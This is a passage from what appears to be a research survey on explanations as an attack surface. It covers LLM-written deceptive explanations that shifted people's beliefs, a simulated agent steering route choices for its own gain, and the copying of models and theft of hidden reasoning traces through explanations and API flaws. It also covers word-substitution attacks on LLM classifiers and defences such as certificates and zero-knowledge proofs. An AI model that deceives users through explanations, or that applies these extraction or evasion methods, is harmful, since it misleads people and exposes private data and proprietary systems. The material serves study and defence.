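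Agreement averaged 3.74 for truthful labels and 3.58 for reversed ones. The difference is statistically significant but very small, even though people could read the review on the screen. The highlighting may have misled them, or they may have skimmed the reviews and accepted whatever label they saw. Telling these two possibilities apart would require a group that saw the reversed labels without highlighting.

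In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half the participants saw only this label, and the rest also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. The feedback was wrong about half the time.

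Wrong labels with explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.32 points more than wrong labels alone did, and lowered belief in true headlines by 0.72 points more. The labels were equally wrong in both groups, so this is good evidence that the explanations themselves misled people. The explanations were written by GPT-3, and current models, which are far stronger, can presumably write more convincing ones.

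Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The deceptive explanations were not necessarily more convincing. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can raise the rating by only one point but lower it by three, so a wrong explanation has more room to change it. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

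*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, also includes people who rated trivia, for a total of 1,192 participants. In one sample item, the researchers marked "The black box in a plane is black" as true. Flight recorders are orange, so the explanation they labelled deceptive was the accurate one. The main results do not depend on the trivia, but the mistake shows how much these experiments rely on researchers labelling statements correctly.

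Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, used questions with less clear-cut answers. They had three language models argue for the second-best answer to each of 500 common-sense questions. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo argued that a government sometimes has too much "trouble", when the other options included "control". Crowd workers rated how convincing each answer was as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation.

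The average score rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5-Turbo's. All three increases were statistically significant, but the comparison between models is doubtful. The scores before anyone read an explanation differed by up to 0.78, more than any model's explanations raised them, even though the answers were the same for all three. GPT-4's larger effect may partly reflect its lower starting point.

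### What helps a reader

Knowing the subject helps people tell wrong answers from correct ones. In Fan and colleagues' study, participants who relied on prior knowledge rated wrong answers 1.29 points below correct ones. But the wrong answers still averaged 4.47, above the middle of the scale, so some participants were evidently confident in wrong answers. The survey option for prior knowledge read "I am confident in the answer, regardless of the explanation", which measures confidence more directly than knowledge.

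In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after reading deceptive explanations. Higher scores on a test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a first impression, did not detectably protect people from these explanations.

Schneider and colleagues prove that some deceptions are impossible to detect without outside knowledge. If a system always labels cats as dogs and gives matching explanations, a person who doesn't know what either animal looks like cannot tell that the labels are wrong.

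Checking the logic of an explanation can help too. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the AI's label was right. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid, but validity made no clear difference for true headlines. They suggest teaching people to spot invalid arguments, but did not test this in the experiment. They also cite their earlier work, in which an AI that phrased its explanations as questions helped people recognise logically flawed statements.

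A reader can check an explanation's facts and logic and still be misled by what it leaves out. Crowd workers rated the factual correctness of GPT-4's arguments for second-best answers at 4.68 out of 5 on average. Ajwani and colleagues had another model label the persuasion techniques in those arguments, and it found selective evidence in 79% of them and logical fallacies in only 11%. They therefore recommend asking a model to argue for several different answers, though they did not test whether this helps.

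There is little evidence that warnings protect people from misleading explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani told every student that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, yet 88% of those who saw the most misleading one would have deployed the model. The warning was clearly not enough, and its effect can't be measured because there was no group that didn't receive it.

Letting people ask their own questions looked more promising. Six other students used an interactive explainer that could show, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them would have deployed the model. The sample is tiny, though, and the result depends on the explainer giving accurate answers, which an adversary who controlled it could prevent.

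Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, tested a countermeasure by its effect on people's choices. Fifty people saw maps of several routes with travel times and picked one. A simulated AI agent then recommended a route that served its own interests, and participants chose again. An agent might do this if, for example, a shop owner had paid for drivers to pass the shop. The table shows how often each kind of explanation changed participants' choices.

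| What the agent gave with its recommendation | Choices changed |
|---|---|
| A long, truthful text with no new information | Over 43% |
| A comparison with worse routes only | Over 43% |
| General formulas for travel time | 15% |
| Flattery in a friendly tone | 18% |
| A plain table ranking the routes by speed | 10.7% |

The plain table was the countermeasure. The agent still recommended the wrong route, but it did not justify the choice, and people could see at once that other routes were faster. The table both removed the persuasive text and made the routes easier to compare, so the trial doesn't show which change mattered more.

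People don't necessarily prefer the safer format. Masters and colleagues asked participants which of the agents they would install in their cars, and 78% chose one of the two that had misled them most often.

Fan and colleagues propose that software check every citation and figure in an explanation and mark each as verified or unverifiable. This would expose invented references, and it could help most with questions too hard for readers to judge from their own knowledge. They did not test the idea. A label that confirms only that a source exists could make a misleading explanation more persuasive if the source does not support the answer. Their results suggest this risk is real, since citations raised trust even though participants had little opportunity to check them.

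## What explanations give away to an adversary

An accurate explanation can still do harm because it contains information about the model, its training data or the input. For example, if a lender publishes a faithful heat map with every decision, a competitor could use the maps to copy the lender's model.

### Three harms and a way to measure them

In September 2026, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday published a systematization of knowledge (SoK) on privacy attacks that compares 25 studies. Thirteen examine extraction, which copies a model; nine examine membership inference, which determines whether a certain record was in the training data; and four examine inversion, which reconstructs private inputs. One study is counted in two groups.

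Membership in the training data can itself be sensitive. If the lender trained its model only on customers who had fallen behind on repayments, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was included also learns that the neighbour had fallen behind.

An adversary can often do some of this from the model's answers alone, so a successful attack does not show how much the explanation contributed. Oksuz and colleagues define that contribution, the marginal leakage, as

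$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q).$$

Here $M$ is the success of the attack $A$, $o$ is the model's output, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is what the adversary already knows and $Q$ is the number of queries. The two terms may differ only in the explanation. In one study of brain-wave recordings, a membership attack was 77% accurate with explanations and 58% without, so the marginal leakage was 19 percentage points.

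Many studies that add explanations to an attack also change other parts of it. Liu and colleagues' 2024 membership attack on image classifiers scored between 0.915 and 0.931, where guessing scores 0.5. But a version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so part of the improvement came from the new procedure.

Oksuz and colleagues also distinguish five ways of obtaining an explanation.

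| Route | How the adversary gets the explanation | Example with the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released | The service returns it with the answer | A competitor submits invented applications and collects the heat maps |
| Attacker-derived | The adversary computes it from the service's answers or from a substitute model | A competitor trains an imitation of the lender's model and explains that |
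| Secondary disclosure | Someone shares, leaks or steals an explanation made for another person | An applicant posts a refusal report online |
| Privileged access | The adversary has the model or its training data | A contractor debugs the model |
| Released global artefact | The owner publishes a simple model that imitates the whole system | The lender publishes a set of rules that approximates its decisions |

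If the lender stopped sending out heat maps, it would close only the first route and would barely hinder a competitor with an imitation model.

### One gradient, all the weights

Copying is easiest to follow in a linear model. Suppose the lender computes a refusal score from 50 facts about the applicant:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b, \qquad \nabla_x f(x) = w.$$

The gradient is the list of weights, so it is the same for every applicant. A competitor who receives one gradient therefore has all 50 weights and can work out $b$ from a single score. Without gradients, the competitor would need the scores of 51 well-chosen applicants to recover the weights and $b$, and would need many more applicants if the model returned only "approved" or "refused".

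A heat map can reveal less than the raw gradient, because gradient attribution drops the signs and divides each value by the total. If a model has two weights, 2 and −0.05, the map shows 97.6% and 2.4%. The competitor learns that one weight is 40 times as large as the other in magnitude, but not that the smaller one lowers the score.

Gradients make neural networks much easier to copy, even though these networks are not linear. Oksuz and colleagues report a 2019 experiment in which Milli and colleagues copied a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while reaching it with labels took 1,000 queries. But a label is one digit, while a gradient has a number for each of the image's 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers. On two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold,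 and the accuracy target was lower.

Explanations written for customers can also help someone copy the model. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case with a different outcome, such as an applicant who earns £3,000 more and gets the loan. Each one marks a point near the model's boundary between approval and refusal. In experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues on a table of personal data, 1,000 queries with counterfactuals produced a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time.

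### From the explanation back to the person

An adversary can also run the algebra backwards, from an explanation to the person it describes. In a linear model, if SHAP replaces absent features with their averages $\bar{x}_j$, the score of feature $j$ and the private value behind it are

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j), \qquad x_j = \bar{x}_j + \frac{\phi_j}{w_j}.$$

Suppose income, in thousands of pounds, has a weight of −0.05 and an average of 30. If income has a score of 0.4 in an applicant's report, the applicant earns $30 + 0.4/(-0.05) = 22$, or £22,000.

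This exact recovery needs a linear model and exact SHAP values, but approximate versions work more widely. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Luo and colleagues that reconstructed customers' data from SHAP reports on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Protecting the training data does not prevent this attack, because the customers' records need not have been in it. Another study inferred people's race or sex from explanations even when the model had never received that information, because other features correlated with it. For images, *DeepLeak* (2026) cites work that reconstructed faces from explanations. Maps computed from a network's activations leaked more than gradient maps did.

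Results on inferring membership in the training data vary more. One attack used the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual. In one setting with home-loan data, it identified 5.13% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. If a pool contained equal numbers of training and other records, about five in six of the flagged records would be from the training data. In several settings with other datasets, the attack did little better than guessing.

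Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe, and that extra detail raises the risk only when the attack can use it.

The 25 studies used images, tables, graphs and sensor recordings, but none used text, and the review lists explanations from language models among the gaps in research. A heat map over a 200-token prompt has only 200 numbers, so it probably reveals little about a model with billions of weights. A chatbot's written reasoning is far more useful to someone trying to copy the model, because they can train another model to write similar reasoning.

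### Reasoning as training material

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The copier sends the teacher many questions $x$, collects its reasoning $r$ and answers $y$, and trains the student to predict that text token by token. The training minimises

$$-\log p_S(r, y \mid x) = -\log p_S(r \mid x) - \log p_S(y \mid x, r),$$

where $p_S$ is the probability that the student assigns. The first term teaches the student how to work through a problem. Without the reasoning, the copier can train only on $-\log p_S(y \mid x)$, and the student has to discover the steps for itself.

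In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a small Qwen model solved 74.9% of a set of school mathematics problems after training on full reasoning, but only 6.1% after training on answers alone. Some of that gap may arise because training on bare answers harms the model, which can stop writing out its steps.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning, or none of it, partly because they fear copying. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) mentions that in February 2026 Anthropic accused several competitors of distilling its models on a large scale.

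*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) points out that full reasoning helps people follow and verify an answer. Honest readers lose much of that help when providers show only a short summary. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), summaries can also introduce invented details and obscure key steps.

### Whether hiding the reasoning is enough

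Zhang and colleagues tested whether someone can copy a model without seeing its real reasoning. They trained a second model to write plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and the published summary. The examples for this training came from a small open model. They then trained student models on the reconstructed reasoning. The teachers were DeepSeek-R1, whose public reasoning allows a comparison, and GPT-5.4 mini, whose reasoning is hidden.

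The table gives the percentage accuracy of a student model with 7 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B). MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

| What the student trained on | R1 as teacher, MATH500 | R1 as teacher, JEEBench | GPT-5.4 mini as teacher, MATH500 | GPT-5.4 mini as teacher, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 71.2 | 28.3 | 71.2 | 28.3 |
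| Answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| Reconstructed reasoning and answers | 71.8 | 36.3 | 73.2 | 31.6 |
| Real reasoning and answers | 72.2 | 43.7 | Hidden | Hidden |

With R1 as the teacher, training on reconstructed reasoning closed about two thirds of the JEEBench gap between training on answers and training on real reasoning. This comparison somewhat favours the copier, because the small open model had itself learned from R1.

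Training on reasoning reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini helped the student model only a little. Compared with no extra training, the student's score rose by 2.0 points on MATH500 and 3.3 on JEEBench, and fell slightly on a coding test. Reconstructed reasoning did far better than answers and summaries, but mainly because training on those made the student worse. GPT-5.4 mini itself scores 91.4% on MATH500 and 85.1% on JEEBench.

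When the full R1 supplied the examples instead of the small model, the student reached 76.0% and 43.7%. But training directly on R1's public reasoning gave 72.2% and 43.7%, so the copier gained little by involving GPT-5.4 mini. The main experiment sent GPT-5.4 mini 10,000 questions for about $173. Sending 15,000 raised the MATH500 score to 80.8%, and a serious competitor could afford many more.

Hiding the reasoning therefore makes copying less effective but doesn't prevent it. A reconstructed rationale can still train the student well even if it doesn't match what the teacher, GPT-5.4 mini, actually did.

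Some researchers would rather publish altered reasoning that people can still use but student models learn little from. Ding and colleagues remove the model's remarks to itself and reorder its intermediate conclusions. The rewriting method in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reduced the small Qwen model's score from 74.9% to 13.6%. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (October 2026) has the same goal.

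Altering the reasoning also has drawbacks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* shows that earlier methods leave visible oddities that put users off and make the altered passages easy to recognise. Someone copying the model can also ignore the published reasoning and reconstruct reasoning from the answers. Anyone checking the reasoning for a planted hint needs the original text that the model generated on its way to the answer.

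### Recovered reasoning

All of this assumes that hidden reasoning stays hidden. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) reports recovering hidden reasoning from models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These providers sent the reasoning to customers in encrypted form, and the customers' software returned it with the next request, so the providers did not have to store it. But the encryption did not tie the text to one customer or conversation, and often not to one model, so the researchers could recover it through a weaker, less protected model from the same provider.

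Panfilov and colleagues had no originals to compare with the recovered text. Their main evidence that it was genuine was its length, which closely followed the number of reasoning tokens that the providers reported for 120 programming problems. Text of the right length can still contain errors, so this evidence doesn't establish that every passage is accurate. The researchers informed the providers before publishing, and afterwards the same attacks no longer worked.

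In one case, the recovered reasoning contained harmful details that the model had left out of its answer. Developers are wary of training models to leave such details out of their reasoning, since the models may learn to disguise them instead. A provider that relies on the final answer being safe therefore has to keep the reasoning secret.

### Private data in reasoning text

Reasoning can also contain the user's secrets. Developers often publish records of their work with coding agents, and these records have included encrypted reasoning that the developers could not read. An adversary's use of this reasoning is secondary disclosure, because the model wrote it for someone else.

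Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions and found at least one sensitive item in the reasoning of 4.9% of them. Sessions from real users, rather than benchmark tests, contained 62 keys for software services, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses, among other things.

The reasoning leaked much less new information than these counts suggest. Of the 704 sensitive items in real users' reasoning, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation, where anyone could read them without decryption. The other 64 (9%) appeared only in the reasoning. Some may have come from the model's stored memory of the user, and others may have remained in the reasoning after the user deleted them from the visible text.

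Requests to clean up a session often caused the problem. When a user asked the agent to remove private data, the model first listed that data in its reasoning. A developer who then checked the visible text would have found it clean.

These figures come only from sessions that people chose to publish, and a language model did the labelling. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more. Even without a flaw in encryption, any company that stores its chatbot's full reasoning may be storing customers' secrets in it, including ones the customers thought they had deleted.

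### Choosing which words to change

Importance scores can help an adversary change a model's answer by altering only a few words, because accurate scores show which words most affect the answer.

Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, measured how much explanations help an attacker choose which words to change in Polish texts such as product reviews and contract clauses. They changed the words that the explanation method scored highest, for example by adding typing errors, and counted how often a correct label became wrong. On small classifiers, changing words chosen by SHAP worked better than changing random words, while changing words chosen by plain gradients worked about as well as changing random ones.

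The paper plots the results for randomly chosen words without listing the numbers, but the gradient results give a rough idea of the gain from using SHAP. Typing errors in five words changed a RoBERTa classifier's labels in 16.8% of cases when the words were chosen with SHAP, and in 8.4% when they were chosen with gradients.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues then used the scores from RoBERTa against three generative models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This is the attacker-derived route, since the attack needed no explanations from the target models. Typing errors changed 3% to 45% of the correct labels, depending on the model and the task. They did not test errors in random words on these models, so it is unknown how much the scores helped. Some of the models were also poor at the tasks, and a model that is close to guessing changes its answer easily. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 45% of the time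 when choosing between two labels.

Better models' labels can be harder to change. In *Precise Language Deception*, Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) replaced words that SHAP ranked as important with synonyms. This changed 7.65% of GPT-4o-mini's correct labels on English news, but only 0.28% on Polish Wikipedia articles. In one news story about school funding, replacing "state" with "commonwealth" changed the label from world news to business.

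They also tried to push news stories towards one particular wrong label. A ranking made for that label succeeded 3.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 2.5% for a general ranking. Gniewkowski and colleagues had no random comparison either. They argue mainly that explanations save effort, estimating that a search without them might have to test up to 500 times as many candidates.

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), which attacks detectors of machine-written text, gives the clearest measure of how much it helps to choose tokens by importance. When the attack chose them at random instead, its success rate fell by about 21 percentage points. These detectors are also classifiers, and none of the three studies made this comparison on a model that was writing free text.

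An attacker can also use a model's internals to choose replacement words. In *Adversarial Lens*, Dhole (2025) took replacements from the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and used them to mislead the same model when it judged the quality of arguments. The model's accuracy fell from 42% to 34%, but that is a difference of about six of the 75 examples, and some replacements made the model more accurate.

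Defenders can also use importance scores. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) uses them to decide which words in a text to check for tampering. Gradients worked best for this, although they were little better than chance at guiding the attack on Polish texts.

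## Defences for attribution scores and what they guarantee

Defences for attribution scores differ most in what they guarantee. Smoothing a model makes its heat maps harder to manipulate, but doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a certain kind of tampering will show up in the scores. A cryptographic proof shows that the explainer computed the scores correctly, but it doesn't help if a lender, for example, trained its model to produce misleading scores.

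### Smoother models

Attacks that edit the input exploit sharp bends in the model, such as the kinks in ReLU units. The softplus function, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, has nearly the same shape as a ReLU, but its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 10$, the slope is 0.27 at $z = -0.1$ and 0.73 at $z = 0.1$. Some developers replace ReLU with softplus and penalise large second derivatives during training.

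A more direct method is to attack the model while training it and penalise any change in the explanation. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, give a general form of this loss:

$$L\big(f(x'), y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(g(f,x),\, g(f,x')\big).$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked copy of a training input $x$, and $y$ is the correct label. The first term is ordinary adversarial training, which teaches the model to label attacked inputs correctly. The second keeps the explanation stable.

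The original version of this penalty, called RAR, used integrated gradients to divide the change in the loss between $x$ and $x'$ among the input features. Scores of +3 and −3 add up to no change in the loss, so ordinary adversarial training would not penalise them. RAR adds their absolute values, giving a penalty of 6. However, the general form of the penalty is zero for a model that gives the same heat map for every input, so Hahnemann and colleagues also penalise departures from the original model's explanations.

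They tested these methods on ResNet20, a small image classifier, with CIFAR-10 photographs. They explained its predictions with GradCAM, which sums the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer, each weighted by its average gradient. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the prediction-preserving attack, the attacker tried to turn the heat map into a square.

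The table gives percentages. PGD-AT, TRADES and MART are standard forms of adversarial training. The methods in the next four rows add an explanation penalty, and their models were trained against the prediction-preserving attack. ATEX and CRC are older defences that train on specially chosen or random noise instead of real attacks.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Maps turned into a square | Accuracy under the explanation-preserving attack |
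|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9 | 99.8 | 0 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1 | 0.3 | 35.0 |
| TRADES | 79.8 | 0.3 | 31.2 |
| MART | 74.6 | 0.1 | 38.0 |
| PGD-AT with penalty | 71.0 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| TRADES with penalty | 88.1 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| MART with penalty | 83.5 | 69.2 | 13.4 |
| RAR | 87.1 | 98.3 | 0.3 |
| ATEX | 87.8 | 30.8 | 2.6 |
| CRC | 77.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 |

Ordinary adversarial training almost eliminated forged maps, even though it doesn't train on explanations. Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that it works better than the specialised methods, and it was also about six times faster. They don't know why it works. One possible reason is that GradCAM builds its map from the last layer's activations, and those activations must be fairly stable for the model's labels to be stable.

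The conclusion needs some qualification, because TRADES with an explanation penalty stopped the forgeries as well as plain TRADES did and lowered accuracy by only 4 points, compared with 12. The other penalties may have failed because the researchers found no settings that worked well against this attack. Ordinary adversarial training was also only a partial defence against the explanation-preserving attack, which still reduced accuracy under TRADES from 79.8% to 31.2% while barely changing the maps.

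Adversarial training can stabilise GradCAM on photographs, but it is doubtful whether this result carries over to text. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, the adversarially trained BERT had the least stable integrated gradients scores of the three models. Their attack swapped whole words, and integrated gradients depends on the model's behaviour all the way from the baseline to the input, so such training may do little to stabilise its scores.

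### Several explainers at once

An auditor can also average the maps from several explainers. Suppose four explainers each give the postcode 60% of the credit for a refusal, and the income and the name 20% each. An attack on one explainer moves all of the postcode's credit to the income. In the average, the postcode still leads by 45% to 35%. If the attack does the same to two explainers, the income leads by 50% to 30%.

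Averaging scores from different explainers helps because many attacks, such as the facade network and Noppel and colleagues' backdoors, usually fool only the kind of explainer they target. This evidence is indirect, since those experiments tested explainers one at a time.

An attacker who knows which explainers are in the set can run Dombrowski and colleagues' search on the average instead of a single map. If the attacker can compute gradients through all $M$ explainers, the search takes roughly $M$ times as much computation. The attacker only has to move the average far enough, which doesn't require fooling every explainer. Mia and Pritom did something similar for explainers that use only the model's outputs, combining detectors for LIME and SHAP in one system.

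The auditor could keep the set of explainers secret, or draw one at random after the lender hands over the model. Hahnemann and colleagues put the number of explanation methods at 150 or more, and the draw could include LIME-LLM, whose fluent queries are harder to recognise. If the lender's manipulation fools three out of five explainers, a random draw has a 40% chance of picking one that it doesn't fool. But honest explainers often disagree, so a map that differs from the lender's is a reason to investigate, not proof of tampering.

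### A certificate for altered words

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) gives a guarantee for classifiers that decide by a vote over many fragments of the text. The guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the altered words.

1. The software picks $k$ of the text's $d$ words at random and masks the rest.
2. An ordinary classifier $h$ labels what is left.
3. After many repetitions, usually 1,000, the most common label $\hat y$ becomes the final answer.
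4. Each word $i$ gets a score based on how often the subsets $z$ that contain it produce the final label:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,P\big(h(z) = \hat y \mid i \in z\big).$$

The scores add up to the final label's share of the vote. Computing them requires no extra runs of the classifier, because the software has already collected the votes.

For example, the four-word review "Film was rather dull" has six pairs of words, all of which are used. An attacker replaces "dull" with "muted", which the classifier mistakes for praise.

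| Pair | Label with "dull" | Label with "muted" |
|---|---|---|
| film, was | Positive | Positive |
| film, rather | Negative | Negative |
| was, rather | Negative | Negative |
| film, last word | Negative | Positive |
| was, last word | Negative | Positive |
| rather, last word | Negative | Positive |

The original review is negative by five votes to one. "Rather" and "dull" score 0.25, because every pair that contains them is negative, and the other two words score 0.17. After the swap, the review is positive by four votes to two. "Muted" scores 0.25, "film" and "was" score 0.17, and "rather" scores 0.08.

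The attacker could not have avoided exposing the new word, "muted". The three pairs without it keep their labels, and only one of them is positive, so the attacker had to turn all three pairs containing "muted" positive to win the vote. That gives the word the highest possible score.

Wang and Jia prove a general version of this. If an attacker changes the final label by altering at most $T$ words, at least $r$ of the altered words will be among the $e$ highest-scoring words. The software computes $r$ from the votes on the original text.

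If the original label leads by 65% to 35% among the four-word subsets of a 20-word text, an attacker who alters one word must switch the votes of at least 15% of the subsets to overturn the result. Only the 20% of subsets that contain the altered word can switch, so at least three quarters of them must now vote for the new label. Any other word shares about 16% of its subsets with the altered word, so the proportion of its subsets that vote for the new label can rise by at most 16 percentage points. The altered word must therefore rank first unless that proportion was already 59% or more for some other word. An attacker who alters several words can spread the switches among them, which weakens the guarantee.

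Earlier certificates limit how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. This helps against prediction-preserving attacks, but not against explanation-preserving attacks, which already keep the explanation stable. Wang and Jia instead prove that the scores must reveal altered words whenever the label changes, though this guarantee does not cover attacks that leave the label unchanged. They describe their certificate as the first against explanation-preserving attacks.

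The proof also has limits. It keeps the number of words fixed, so it covers replacements but not insertions. It takes the classifier as given, so it doesn't cover a developer who trains the classifier to deceive. Because the software estimates the votes by sampling, the guarantee holds with 99% confidence in the main tests. The calculation starts from the original text, so someone who receives only the altered version can't compute the guarantee.

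### Where the certificate has been tested

Wang and Jia tested the certificate on BERT classifiers for film reviews and news, masking 80% of the words and drawing 10,000 subsets. The share of altered words that the explanation was guaranteed to include rose when the explanation listed more words and fell when the attacker could alter more. For images, they treated each patch as a word, masked 95% of the patches and listed the top 5%. The table gives the average percentage of altered patches that the list was guaranteed to include.

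| Images | 1 altered patch | 3 altered patches | 5 altered patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 77 | 64 |
| ImageNette | 96 | 89 | 84 |
| ImageNet-100 | 86 | 74 | 63 |

Real attacks on text can exceed the certificate's range. Wang and Jia used one to three altered words when they tested how its settings affect the guarantee, but their attack on long IMDb film reviews replaced about 14 words on average. EnsembleSHAP's scores still worked well in that experiment. Deleting the highest-scoring 10% of words changed the label in 98% of the attacked reviews, compared with 84.5% for Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP approximates. The comparison favours EnsembleSHAP because Wang and Jia computed the Shapley values for the underlying classifier, not for the vote.

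Wang and Jia also tested EnsembleSHAP on two generative models, without a certificate. Vicuna-7B responded to many fragments of a prompt, and software flagged the prompt as harmful if more than 10% of the responses indicated that it was. They checked whether the ten highest-scoring words came from the harmful request hidden in the prompt. EnsembleSHAP found 58%, 38% and 29% of the request's words for three types of attack, and LIME found 57%, 28% and 29%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and two newer attacks, deleting the top-scoring 20% of the prompt changed the decision in 88% and 94% of cases.

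Extending the certificate to free text would be hard, because the proof counts votes for labels. A second program could label each answer, for example by whether it approves the loan. The certificate would then cover the decision but not the wording, and only if the attacker could not mislead the second program.

Another option is to vote on every token. With 10,000 subsets per token, a 100-token answer would take a million model runs. If each token's guarantee held with 99% confidence and the errors were independent, all 100 would hold with 37% confidence.

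The guarantee also requires small subsets. In the Vicuna test, each subset contained 60% of the words. In the 20-word example, that would mean subsets of 12 words, and the attacker would need to switch only a quarter of the altered word's subsets. Any other word would share 58% of its subsets with the altered word, so the guarantee would disappear. But a chatbot given only a fifth of a prompt will often be unable to answer it. Wang and Jia could use subsets that small with BERT partly because they had fine-tuned it on masked text.

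### Proof that the explainer ran honestly

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses two cryptographic tools to stop a company from explaining a fairer model than the one it runs. The first, a commitment, is a short string that ties the company to certain model weights without revealing them. The second, a zero-knowledge proof, lets a customer check that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. The procedure is as follows for a bank that explains its decisions with LIME.

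1. The bank publishes a commitment to its weights before it receives any applications. It also fixes LIME's settings and commits to a secret random number.
2. The customer sends an application and another random number. The two numbers together determine which altered copies LIME uses, so the bank can't keep drawing new copies until it gets a flattering explanation.
3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof. The proof covers the choice of copies, the model's output on each one and the linear model fitted to them.
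4. The customer's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

Proving every step of the fitting would be slow, so the bank proves only that the result is good enough. Let $\ell(w)$ be the quantity that LIME minimises, $w$ the bank's solution and $w^*$ the best possible one. The bank also supplies a value $B$ that is provably no larger than $\ell(w^*)$. Then

$$\ell(w) - \ell(w^*) \le \ell(w) - B.$$

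If $\ell(w)$ is 5.02 and $B$ is 5.00, the bank's solution is within 0.02 of the best, and nobody has to repeat the search.

With 300 altered copies, the bank took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a 13-kilobyte proof, which the customer could check in 0.12 seconds. A variant of LIME that first looks for the nearest input with a different label took nearly five minutes. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units and at most 23 inputs, so they had fewer than 1,000 weights.

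Proofs of a model's answers, without explanations, have reached far larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a version of Qwen2.5-32B processed a sequence of 4,096 tokens, and each proof takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics card. A LIME explanation that runs the model on 300 altered copies of a prompt would take 7.7 hours to prove one run at a time, and a long prompt may need more copies. Sable is also not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that proofs of this kind would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, which would allow only about 67 explanations at 300 runs each.

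Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It handles a 400.7-billion-parameter model at about 111 tokens per second, so 300 prompts of 1,024 tokens would take about 46 minutes. Neither system proves the fitting step, although adding that proof should be a small change.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that full proofs of this kind cover an integer version of the model, not the one a provider normally runs. Sable's integer version picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A proved explanation would therefore describe the customer's answer only if the integer version also produced that answer. Song proposes checking random samples of the provider's normal computation instead. With the default settings, a provider could get nearly half of the computation wrong and still pass, which is more than enough to alter a heat map.

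### Why a valid proof can still mislead

ExpProof proves that LIME ran correctly on the committed model. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove whether the model was designed to manipulate the explanations. A lender could therefore commit to a model trained with Makrut and issue valid proofs of misleading explanations. Explanations that are wrong because of LIME's ordinary errors would also pass the check.

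Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a proof of how the developer trained the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports such proofs for language models of up to 13 billion parameters, with a proving time of about 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge on the largest model. These proofs show only that training followed a declared recipe. They remain valid if the recipe includes Makrut's extra error term or poisoned data, so someone still has to inspect the training objective and the data.

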